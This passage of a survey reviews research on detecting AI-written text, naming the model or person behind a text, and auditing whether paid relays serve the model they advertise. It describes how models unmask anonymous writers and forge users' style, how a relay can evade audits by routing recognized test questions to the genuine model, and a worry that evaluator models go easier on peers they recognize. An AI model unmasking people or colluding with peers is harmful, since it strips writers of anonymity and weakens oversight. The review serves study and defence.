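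The models' explanations suggest that they treat hedged statements as a sign of AI prose, openly stated morals as a sign of AI ideas, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. These cues match earlier research on AI writing. However, an explanation may not reflect what produced the verdict. The researchers found that different models gave the same verdict more often than they gave the same deciding evidence for it.

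### People writing in a second language

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven early detectors on essays by American eighth-graders and essays from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, but they made few such errors on the eighth-graders' essays. The researchers traced the difference to perplexity. People with a smaller vocabulary write more predictable sentences, which a detector based on loss can easily mistake for a chatbot's.

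At the end of 2025, Mikros still listed high false-positive rates for non-native writers among the limitations of current detectors. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that the best detectors have largely overcome this problem, at least for one kind of essay. Their collection includes 657 essays by people learning English, and their stated reasons for excluding documents don't seem to apply to these. Pangram flagged no human-written English text, so it flagged none of these essays, and Carbon flagged at most one. Pangram's zero errors in 657 essays are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.5%.

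That evidence is indirect, and the detectors may have trained on the essays, which come from a dataset that has been public since 2023. The result also does not apply to weaker detectors. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged 2.15% of the English human texts, or about 208. If a third of the flagged texts were learners' essays, its error rate for learners would be above 10%, and the overall average would not show it.

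The cues may even have reversed, so that a language learner's mistakes would count as evidence of a human author. In one example, Fable 5.2 classified a story's prose as human-written because of "non-idiomatic and ungrammatical slips". But learners have good reason to let a chatbot correct those mistakes, which would move their work into the category of polished text, where verdicts depend most on the definition.

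O'Sullivan objects to using stylometry as the sole basis for accusing a student. Students' writing changes as they learn and varies with the task, help from tutors and grammar checkers, and illness or stress. A departure from a student's earlier style is therefore weak evidence of cheating. This objection applies most strongly to methods that compare a student's writing with a stored profile, but even a detector that needs no profile can't show whether any help the student received was allowed.

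### How well people do without a detector

People's ability to recognize AI text depends heavily on their experience with it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked people to judge whether each of 300 nonfiction articles was written by a human or by AI. Five people who often wrote with language models voted on each article, and the majority was wrong about only one. People who rarely used such models did little better than guessing.

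The experienced readers beat most of the automatic detectors available at the time. But having five people read each article carefully would be too slow and expensive for a busy website, and a single reader would make more mistakes than a majority vote of five. The AI articles came from 2024 models, so the result may not hold for 2026 models. A reader's feeling that a text "sounds like AI" is weak evidence unless that reader has seen a lot of AI writing.

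### Short chat messages

The documents in the study by Desai and colleagues averaged 751 words, whereas a chat message may have 20. Word frequencies are almost useless at that length. Suppose "the" makes up 6% of a writer's words. Chance alone would typically move the measured rate by about half a percentage point in a sample of 2,000 words, but by about five points in a message of 20. That is nearly as much as the rate itself, so a message with no "the" reveals very little about its author.

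Short messages also give other methods less evidence, because they have fewer tokens to predict and less room for habits of structure or argument. Przystalski and colleagues mention a joint 2024 contest in which some teams built detectors and others tried to disguise AI text. None of the submitted disguises hindered the detectors more than simple tricks such as replacing characters or shortening the text.

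People also do badly at telling chatbots from humans in live chat. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had each judge chat with a person and a language model at the same time for five minutes. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

A site can get more evidence by combining messages from one account. A hundred messages of 20 words total 2,000 words, Eder's lower figure for identifying an author. Combining messages works only if one writer produced them all. If a person writes most messages but lets a chatbot answer the difficult ones, the sample is mixed, and a verdict on the whole account could be wrong about many individual messages.

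## Naming the model or the person behind a text

To name the author of a message, a site has to identify the specific model or person that wrote it, not just classify the text as AI or human. This identification problem has many more than two possible answers.

### Where a model's style comes from

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell which model had written a text. They were testing whether language models write alike, as their training might suggest, since they learn from much the same material, such as web pages, Wikipedia and public code.

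Part of a model's style comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified which of four open models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) had produced a text 87.3% of the time when the models had only been pretrained, against 25% by chance. After pretraining, developers tune a model to answer requests, typically with example answers and people's ratings. For tuned versions of the same four models, accuracy was 96.3%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the untuned models continued web pages and the tuned ones answered requests.

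Formatting habits seem to come mostly from tuning. When the researchers replaced all the words with a placeholder and kept only formatting such as bold type, headings and bullet points, the classifier still identified the tuned models 77.7% of the time. It identified the untuned models 38.5% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

The settings that control how randomly a model picks its words had little effect. A classifier trying to distinguish one Llama model's answers under two such settings was right at most 59.6% of the time, against 50% by chance.

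### Choosing among several models

A multi-class classifier calculates a score for every model it knows. In the simplest kind, each feature of the text has a weight for each model, and the score *s* is the weighted sum. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

In this invented example, the text contains the word "certainly" once and two phrases in bold:

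| Invented data | Weight of "certainly" | Weight of each bold phrase | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 73% |
| Model B | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 16% |
| Model C | −0.3 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 11% |

The classifier picks Model A. During training, it adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

In *Probing the Uniquely Identifiable Linguistic Patterns of Conversational AI Agents*, Zahid, Madusanka and colleagues (2024) used a classifier of this kind on texts from five models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2. It reached an F1 of 0.969, compared with about 0.20 for guessing, and a neural network that worked directly from the text reached 0.991. But the texts answered only ten prompts, about 20 times per model, and the researchers describe only an 80:20 split into training and test data. Answers to the same prompt were probably in both parts,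 so the classifiers may have recognized a model's usual answer as well as its style.

Sun and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Their classifier, a fine-tuned neural network, correctly named the chatbot behind 97.1% of the answers held back from training. To find out which features of the text the classifier relied on, they altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time in every row.

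| Version of the text | Accuracy over five chatbots |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Without punctuation and formatting | 95.1% |
| Same, with the words shuffled | 88.9% |
| Same, with the letters shuffled | 39.1% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Word choice alone was thus enough to identify the model behind most answers, since shuffling the words destroys the grammar. A classifier given only the first token was right about 50% of the time. ChatGPT often opened with "certainly", while Claude tended to refer back to the prompt with phrases such as "based on the text". The figures for paraphrases and translations come from classifiers trained on text rewritten in the same way. A classifier trained only on ordinary answers might do much worse on rewritten text.

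Closely related models are harder to separate. For four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, accuracy fell to 59.8%, against 25% by chance.

Like the classifiers for browsing agents, these classifiers have to pick an author from their training data, even when the text is by someone else. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT.

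### Which model wrote a program

Models have recognizable habits in code too. For *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues had eight models write 32,000 programs in C. Given five candidate models, their classifier picked the right one 95.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. It told GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o 97.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The tasks came from only 300 templates with different details filled in, so the classifier had probably trained on programs similar to most of the test programs.

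Comments, the notes that programmers write for human readers, were the strongest clue. Removing them lowered one network's accuracy at picking which of five models wrote a program from 92.7% to 85.5%. In a program that only prints one line, GPT-4o added a comment to each step and GPT-4.1 added none. Bisztray and colleagues suspect that OpenAI tuned the two models on different coding examples.

*The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports that models also leave fingerprints in the structure of their code. According to Barkhordar and Thapa's summary in *Style, Not Self* (2026), accuracy in identifying which of five models wrote the code stayed above 90% (chance is 20%) even after minification, which strips out comments and spacing and usually shortens names. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) attributes code from four models in four programming languages by separating information specific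 to each model from information shared by all the models' solutions.

Barkhordar and Thapa tested whether models can recognize their own code without training. They showed each of five models one solution at a time and asked whether the model had written it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on a model's own code and on other models' code, was between 49% and 58%, where chance is 50%.

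When shown two solutions side by side, most of the models tended to pick the longer one as their own. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked its own code 84% of the time against DeepSeek's, which was usually shorter, but only 31.5% of the time against GPT-5's, which was usually longer. After the researchers removed comments and type labels and standardized names and layout, ten of twelve retested results were at chance. A trained classifier could still separate most pairs, so the code contained evidence that the models weren't using.

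An early version of one prompt listed the authors' names in the same order as the solutions. Most models scored 86% to 99% just by following the order, which shows how easily a test can exaggerate a model's ability to identify authors.

### Agents that recognize their peers

A model that checks other models' work might be more lenient toward one it recognizes. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) studied this risk in TRUST, a system in which several models analyze political statements in assigned roles (critical, balanced or charitable) and a rule-based supervisor gives a credibility score. Earlier research had found that models' scores depended partly on the presumed author of the work. Removing model names from the prompts reduced this bias but didn't eliminate it.

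Dietrich collected analyses of 55 statements by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large, with the names removed, and tested whether classifiers could still tell who had written them:

| Classifier | Classes | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, no examples | 4 | 25% | 20–24% accuracy |
| Llama 3.3, 40 examples | 4 | 25% | 38.7% accuracy |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no examples | 4 | 25% | 70.4% accuracy |
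| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 40 examples | 4 | 25% | 99.6% accuracy |
| T5, a small trained model | 5 | 20% | F1 of 0.978 on 24 new statements |

Dietrich suggests that Claude did better than Llama partly because it recognized its own writing. The detailed results don't fit this well, since Claude, when given no examples, identified 97% of Gemini's analyses and only 79% of its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also a much newer and more capable model than Llama 3.3.

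T5's fifth class, "unknown", consisted of texts by Qwen and Llama. The training data apparently included examples of both, so the result doesn't show how T5 would classify texts by a model that wasn't in that data.

Some of the clues were stock phrases. GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote "not verifiable as stated", and removing names from a prompt doesn't remove such phrases from the output. Dietrich concludes that the output itself needs paraphrasing. The experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that even paraphrasing might not be enough against a classifier trained on paraphrases. Dietrich tested only recognition, not whether recognizing a peer changed the scores.

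### Naming the lab without a list

In their study of human and AI text, Desai and colleagues also asked five general-purpose models to name a text's source, without giving them examples or a list of candidates. The texts were 2,542 stories, news articles and op-eds written by 34 models from 11 labs, using 25 prompts for each kind. A random guess among the 11 labs would be right about 9% of the time.

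| Detector | Right lab: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Right lab: the other eight labs' texts | Right lab: all texts | Right exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |

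Fable's 99.8% is a recall, and its precision was much lower. Its attributions to Anthropic were correct only 51% of the time, and those to OpenAI 39%, because it also attributed many texts from smaller labs to these two. These precisions depend on the mix of texts. The eight labs outside the big three supplied 21 of the 34 models, and precision for Anthropic would be higher on a site where most AI text comes from the big three.

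The detectors were not generally better at judging their own lab's writing. Fable was right about 99.3% of the Claude texts and all the OpenAI and Google texts. Opus did about as well on op-eds in seven other languages, including Hindi and Japanese, as on English ones.

Fable correctly named the exact model for 64% of texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same lab instead. A new model's name and writing probably need time to spread through the web pages that later models learn from. For now, a site using such a detector may be able to learn that a text reads like Claude, but not which version wrote it.

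### Traits of the three big labs

Each detector also had to explain its answers. Desai and colleagues sorted these explanations into recurring traits, and Fable, Opus and Argon described the three big labs in similar ways:

| Lab's models | Content and tone | Wording and punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Hedged claims, openly stated gaps in the evidence, aphorisms, sparse dialogue | Curly quotation marks, no comma before the last "and" in a list, one-line paragraphs in stories |
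| Claude | Fair treatment of opposing views, dry wit, quiet endings | Spaces around dashes, clauses joined by repeated "and" in stories |
| Gemini | Clichés, invented sources and quotations in news, common default names for characters | Stacked adjectives, intensifiers, a mix of curly and straight quotation marks |

These traits come from the detectors' explanations of their verdicts, and Claude Opus 5.5 sorted them. The punctuation habits would be the easiest to lose, since a website or text editor that standardizes quotation marks and dashes would erase several of them even if nobody was trying to disguise the text.

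### Why Kimi K3 passes for Claude

The Chinese company Moonshot released the model Kimi K3 in July 2026. No detector attributed any of Kimi K3's 75 texts to Moonshot. Fable, Opus and Argon attributed at least 89% of them to Claude, and did the same with texts from GLM-5.3, a model from another Chinese company, Zhipu.

One explanation is distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Sun and colleagues showed that this can pass on a style. When they tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, against 50% by chance. They also tuned one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

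US security agencies stated in an advisory, cited by Desai and colleagues, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also reported a Moonshot campaign to extract Claude's output between May and July 2026.

The rival explanation is that a detector defaults to a familiar name when it doesn't recognize a style, much as the classifier without Grok defaulted to "ChatGPT". This happened with the older Kimi K2. Opus and Argon attributed 88% and 93% of its texts to Claude, yet found few of Claude's traits in them. Desai and colleagues think defaulting explains most of the cases in which the detectors attributed an open model's text to Claude.

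It doesn't explain Kimi K3 well, though. Fable correctly named Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% by K2.6, the two releases before K3, so it could recognize Moonshot's earlier style. K3 came out after Fable's knowledge cutoff in June 2026, but so did GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, and Fable named the right lab for all of their texts. The detectors also found dry wit and other Claude traits far more often in K3's texts than in those of earlier Kimi models.

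Word counts, which don't depend on a detector, support the same conclusion. Desai and colleagues calculated Burrows's Delta from the 150 most common words and 16 features such as punctuation and sentence length. With one exception, the newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models were 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest Claude or GPT model. Two random halves of a single model's texts were about 0.2 apart, so these models were nearly as close to a Claude or GPT model as a model is to itself. The nearest model to K3 was a Claude model in stories, news and op-eds.

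Part of this resemblance may reflect a general trend, because recent models from several labs share a dense style. When the researchers controlled for six measures of density, K3 was still closest to Claude, but its shift towards Claude since the previous Kimi release shrank to 48% of its original size.

K3 therefore does write like Claude. Distillation is the likely reason, but that is less certain. A style comparison can't distinguish deliberate copying from training on web pages that already contain a lot of Claude's writing, and some of the reports come from Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot. The reports also don't always match the style evidence. Anthropic reported that Alibaba had distilled Claude into Qwen versions 3.5 to 3.7, yet Fable attributed 89% of texts by Qwen3.6 27B to Alibaba. Perhaps Alibaba mainly copied skills such as coding, which would affect prose less.

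### Naming a person

Desai and colleagues also asked models to name the human author of a text, again with no list of candidates, writing samples or web access. Their largest collection was 15,136 peer reviews written for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference never published these reviews or revealed who wrote them, so the models can't have memorized the answers. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the paper who had co-chaired the conference program, ran this test alone so that his co-authors never saw the reviews.

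| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% |
| Recent papers on language technology (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% |
| Recent stories | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% |
| Recent Reddit comments (username) | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% |
| Recent public peer reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% |

The test had no fixed chance level because any name was a possible answer. For 2,000 of the ICML reviews, the researchers also gave Fable the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers. A random pick from that list would be right 0.03% of the time. With the list, Fable's accuracy rose from 55% to 76%.

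The Reddit result doesn't apply to typical comments, because the comments studied each had at least 200 words and came from 32 communities chosen as likely to contain long posts. Accuracy ranged from 79% in a community about C++ programming to 13% in one about anthropology. Very active users also contributed more comments, and Fable's accuracy falls from 31% to 24% when every user counts equally.

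Style was only part of the evidence. Fable named the reviewer for 80% of the public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, and for 17% of the rest. In a small test with 34 papers, Opus named a co-author for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. Knowing who works on a topic accounted for much of the success with papers. It mattered less for public reviews, where 28% of reviewers were named from the review itself but only 2% from the title and abstract of the reviewed paper.

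### Familiarity with the writer

A detector of this kind can learn a writer's profile during training, so nobody has to give it one. People who publish a lot under one name leave many examples of their subjects, opinions and phrasing on the web. A model that has learned to associate these traits with the name can recognize them in an unsigned text.

To test this, Desai and colleagues gave models only a name or username and asked them to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable identified none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, but correctly attributed about 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3. Across the other collections, Opus and Argon were correct 1% to 4% of the time for writers rated 0 and about 60% of the time for writers rated 3.

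Fable also identified writers more often when they had a larger public presence. It correctly attributed 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the same community over a year, but only 2% of comments by users with none. It also attributed all 34 stories by writers with at least 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of stories by writers without a profile there.

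Familiarity is a plausible explanation, but the evidence is correlational because outsiders can't inspect the models' training data. The researchers counted how often each ICML reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in an open collection of web text, and these counts had a correlation of only 0.31 with Fable's accuracy. Guessing could also produce some of the pattern. A model that guesses a well-known person whenever it can't identify the writer will be right more often about well-known people. But lucky guesses can't plausibly explain 69% accuracy on comments by active Reddit users.

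More computation can help a model identify accounts it knows only a little. On Reddit accounts that Fable knew only a little, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. This group had only 19 accounts, so the exact figures are uncertain. For very familiar accounts, accuracy was around 90% at every effort level.

### What is left of anonymity

The average accuracies understate the risk to well-known writers, because Fable's stated confidence helps show which of its answers are right. On the public texts, a quarter of its answers had a stated confidence of at least 25%, and 87% of those were right, which works out to about four-fifths of all its correct answers. Someone trying to unmask writers could keep only these answers. About one in eight would still name the wrong person, which could do serious harm if the text came from a whistleblower or a critical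 reviewer.

People who have published little under any name are much safer from this method, while those with a large public record have few defenses. Deleting old posts doesn't remove what existing models have learned from them. Having another model paraphrase the text helps partly. It lowered Opus's accuracy from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments and from 41% to about 16% on a set of private reviews.

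Safeguards in the detecting models could also help, but they are inconsistent. When the researchers ran Fable on the 1,258 Reddit comments, it gave no answer for 323 of them through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the programming interface.

A model that is familiar with a user can also forge that user's writing. Given only a username and a community, Opus wrote two imitation comments for each of 565 Reddit accounts. For 166 of these accounts, Opus rated the user as familiar and had identified them from real comments. When shown its own imitations, Opus named the target from at least one of them for 74 of those 166 accounts (45%). Because Opus judged its own forgeries, it is unclear whether they would fool other detectors or people who know the user. Still, a forum that verifies returning users by writing style can't assume that an impostor first has to collect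 samples of a user's posts.

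## Checking that an agent is the one it claims to be

A customer who pays for a language model is in a better position than a forum that has to judge whatever its users post, because the customer can keep questioning the model until there is enough evidence. The customer also has only one claim to test, that the model answering is the one they were billed for.

Customers may not get the model they request when they use a relay, a third-party service that resells access to other companies' models. The relay chooses which model answers each request, and it saves money if it substitutes a cheaper one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, traced 17 unofficial relays that researchers had used for 187 papers. If a relay swapped the model, the results in such a paper came from a model the paper doesn't name.

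### Active fingerprinting

Asking a model for its name is a poor way to check its identity. SOLAR-10.7B identified itself to researchers as GPT-3, and several other open models identified themselves as ChatGPT, probably because they were trained on ChatGPT's output. A relay can also add a system prompt, a hidden instruction that sets the name the model gives.

Active fingerprinting uses questions that different models answer differently, whether or not the answers are true. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, settled on eight questions, after trying about 50. Useful kinds included "Who created you?", requests for something harmful, ethical questions with an expected answer, and sentences that mix several languages. LLMmap processes the answers in three steps:

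1. An existing language model turns each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. A small neural network condenses all eight pairs into a single list of 384 numbers, the model's fingerprint.
3. The program compares this fingerprint with the stored ones and picks the closest.

During training, the network learns to produce similar fingerprints for the same model under different system prompts and settings, and different fingerprints for different models. Pasquini and colleagues tested it on 42 models, with system prompts and settings not used in training. A random guess would be right 2.4% of the time.

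| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on all 42 models, three questions | 90% |
| Classifier trained on all 42 models, eight questions | 95% |
| Closest stored fingerprint, eight questions | 91% |
| Closest stored fingerprint, for a model left out of training | 81% |

The last row is probably the best guide to everyday use, since new models appear constantly and users would want to add each one's fingerprint without retraining the network.

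Modified versions of a model are harder to identify. LLMmap did worst on Llama 3 70B, which it tended to confuse with closely related models such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on tracing modified models to their original models. It ranked the correct original first in 5 of 22 cases and among its top three in 11.

### Comparing two sets of answers

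A customer who only wants to test one claim doesn't need a library of fingerprints. Two sets of answers to the same prompts are enough, one from the relay and one from a source that the customer trusts to run the claimed model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, which asks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

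MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the trusted source, y and y′ are two answers from the relay, k measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average over many pairs. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, answers are about as similar between the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero.

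Suppose the prompt asks for a color, and the trusted model outputs "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the relay's model outputs each half the time. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two answers from the trusted model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The probability is 0.50 for two answers from the relay's model, and also 0.50 for one answer from each model. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this kind of all-or-nothing score to compare which tools an agent chooses in set situations, so the method isn't limited to text.

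For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. To see how large a difference chance alone would produce, an auditor can randomly split all the answers into two sets, recalculate MMD² and repeat this many times. If the original value is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones, the auditor rejects the claim at the 5% level.

The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model, using an average of 10 answers to each of 25 prompts. The alterations were watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in word choice) and quantization (storing the model's weights at lower precision to save memory and computing time).

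In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared the answers from 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models, with those from the weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints gave answers from a different distribution, including all four run by Perplexity and three of Amazon's four. At the significance level they used, fewer than one endpoint would be expected to fail by chance. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test doesn't show why an endpoint differs. Quantization, a watermark or a badly implemented setting could each explain the difference. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

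### Audits of relays

Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap on 24 endpoints from three unofficial relays. Eleven (45.8%) matched a model other than the one advertised. For example, endpoints advertised as GPT-5 on two of the relays looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

To estimate the error rates, the researchers set up six endpoints of their own, three serving the model they claimed to serve and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest endpoints in 3% of checks and missed the substitutes in 5%. The figures for Model Equality Testing were 4.7% and 18.7%. If LLMmap's 3% false-alarm rate held for the relays, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, far fewer than 11.

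Some of the 11 may still be errors. One relay's GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. A relay has no obvious reason to supply a more expensive model than the customer ordered.

An endpoint can also pass a fingerprint check and still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its own fingerprint at all three relays, but its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google. Either LLMmap missed a substitute, or the relays ran the right model in a way that made it much worse. A customer would want to know in either case, so a fingerprint check should be combined with a quality test.

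### Cheaper tests in 2026

Later tests ask for very short answers, which makes it affordable to ask the same thing many times.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models in four languages for random choices, such as a number, color, animal or city. Models' choices are biased, and the biases differ between models, so the frequencies of a model's answers serve as its fingerprint. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly said 47, and Qwen3-Max said 42 every time.

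*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models choose from short lists. The test uses chi-squared to compare the answer counts for each of five prompts, then combines the five results into one p-value.

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask for obscure numerical facts near the limit of the claimed model's knowledge. The model often repeats the same wrong number for these, which other models are less likely to give. The test first measures how often the genuine model's answers differ from its earlier ones, then flags a relay whose answers differ from those earlier answers significantly more often.

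| What the test asks for | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-word answers | 165 | Equal error rate of 10.6% with about 120 questions, 7.3% with about 600 |
| Choices from a list | 16 | Over 99.5% of verdicts right for the four models examined in detail, with 250 questions |
| Obscure facts | 16 | Caught all 155 substitutions, with no false alarm in 16 checks of the genuine model |

The results aren't directly comparable because each test used different models. With no false alarms in 16 checks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17%. Fang and colleagues used the obscure facts to audit 28 endpoints on six relay platforms and flagged seven.

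Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Miao and colleagues put the price of a 250-question check at 0.3 to 4.8 cents, after a one-time cost of at most $0.96 for the reference. The obscure-facts test costs about $0.67 per check for GPT-6 Astra.

A relay could make detection harder by using the substitute for only some requests. Miao and colleagues turn this into an estimation problem. If a share π of requests goes to the substitute, the probability of an answer is

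p = (1 − π) × p(genuine) + π × p(substitute)

Suppose the genuine model answers "47" 70% of the time and the substitute does so 20% of the time. If the relay returns "47" 55% of the time, then π, the share of requests sent to the substitute, is (0.70 − 0.55) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.3. The full method uses every answer to all five prompts and finds the substitute and the share that fit best. In simulations with an even mix, the typical error in π was about 6 percentage points with 250 questions and 3 points with 1,000. The method works only if the substitute's fingerprint is already stored, and it assumes that the relay chooses at random which requests to send to the substitute.

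### What breaks the check

All these tests compare behavior, which depends on more than which model is running. Miao and colleagues tested this by changing an endpoint's settings while keeping the correct model. After small changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter limit on answers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of its checks. But when hidden instructions asked for lowercase answers or a particular format, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1%. GPT-6 Sol failed every check after larger changes, such as an assigned persona. These failures reflected real changes in the answers, but a customer who took them as proof of substitution would wrongly accuse the relay of switching models.

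Changing the randomness settings has a similar effect on tests that rely on answer frequencies. Tests that rely on memorized facts seem less sensitive. Fang and colleagues tried six configurations on five models, caught all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 checks of the genuine model. A plausible reason for the difference is that a request for a random color has no right answer, so a small change can alter the choice.

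It is unclear whether a quantized model still counts as the one the customer ordered. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 78.2% for the original. The kind of text classifier that can identify a chatbot from a single answer was no better than guessing at telling original models from quantized ones, with about 50% accuracy.

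Studies disagree about how well Model Equality Testing detects 8-bit versions of a model. Gao and colleagues found it good at detecting them, but Cai and colleagues found that it detected them less than 20% of the time for smaller models. For larger models, the test did no better than chance when the 8-bit version supplied only a fifth of the answers.

More sensitive methods require more access to the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that checks how highly the genuine model would have ranked each token in the endpoint's answer. To run this test, the auditor needs a local copy of the genuine model, which rules out closed models such as Claude and GPT-6.

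The same model can give different answers at different providers, even when the providers are honest. Cai and colleagues set two open models to always pick the most probable token, and over 100 prompts no provider's answers exactly matched those from the researchers' own computers. On Bruckner's scale, two samples from one model were typically 0.14 apart, samples from the same model at two providers were 0.23 apart, and samples from two different models were 0.46 apart. But in 10 of 34 comparisons of the same model at two providers, the distance was larger than for the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Using a reference from another provider may therefore cause false alarms, and a threshold high enough to avoid them would miss some substituted models.

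A relay that recognizes the test questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one, and no statistical method will detect the substitution from the answers. LLMmap's published questions are easy to recognize. Pasquini and colleagues simulated a simpler defense that replaced any answer that mentioned the model's name or refused a request. It cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but accuracy recovered when they switched to other kinds of questions.

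Newer tests are designed to look like ordinary traffic. Fang and colleagues generate new questions for each audit target, and the auditor can keep them private. Bruckner suggests rewording simple questions every time but did not test whether the fingerprint still works after rewording. Neither approach helps much if the relay can recognize the auditor's account, so auditors would do better to send the questions from ordinary customers' accounts, mixed with real work.

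### Re-enrollment after an update

Language models, like the early chatbots, drift from their stored profiles as companies update them. Bruckner warns that users have to refresh the profiles after updates, but did not measure drift over several months. Fang and colleagues generate new questions for each version.

Replacing the profile (re-enrollment) is safe if the new sample comes from a source that the endpoint under test can't influence. For an open model, that source can be a copy of the published weights on the auditor's own computer. For a closed model, it is normally the developer's own service, and the auditor should match the new profile to an announced version. The old profile is worth keeping while the developer still offers the old version, because a relay may still be using that version for a good reason.

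Updating the profile from the endpoint itself is unsafe. A system that learns from every session it accepts can follow gradual changes without raising alarms, but this also lets a dishonest relay change the profile step by step. In this invented example, the genuine model again answers "47" 70% of the time and the substitute 20%. Each month, the system accepts the relay if its rate is within 10 percentage points of the profile, then stores that rate as the new profile.

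| Month | Requests sent to the substitute | Rate of "47" | Change from last month | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70% | | |
| 1 | 15% | 62.5% | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 2 | 30% | 55% | 7.5 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 60% | 40% | 7.5 points | 30 points |
| 6 | 90% | 25% | 7.5 points | 45 points |
| 7 | 100% | 20% | 5 points | 50 points |

The relay passes every month, and after seven months the profile describes the substitute, so the genuine model would fail the check. Comparing each sample with the original profile as well would raise an alarm in the second month. A genuine update could also trigger that alarm, so someone has to take a fresh sample from the trusted source before deciding.

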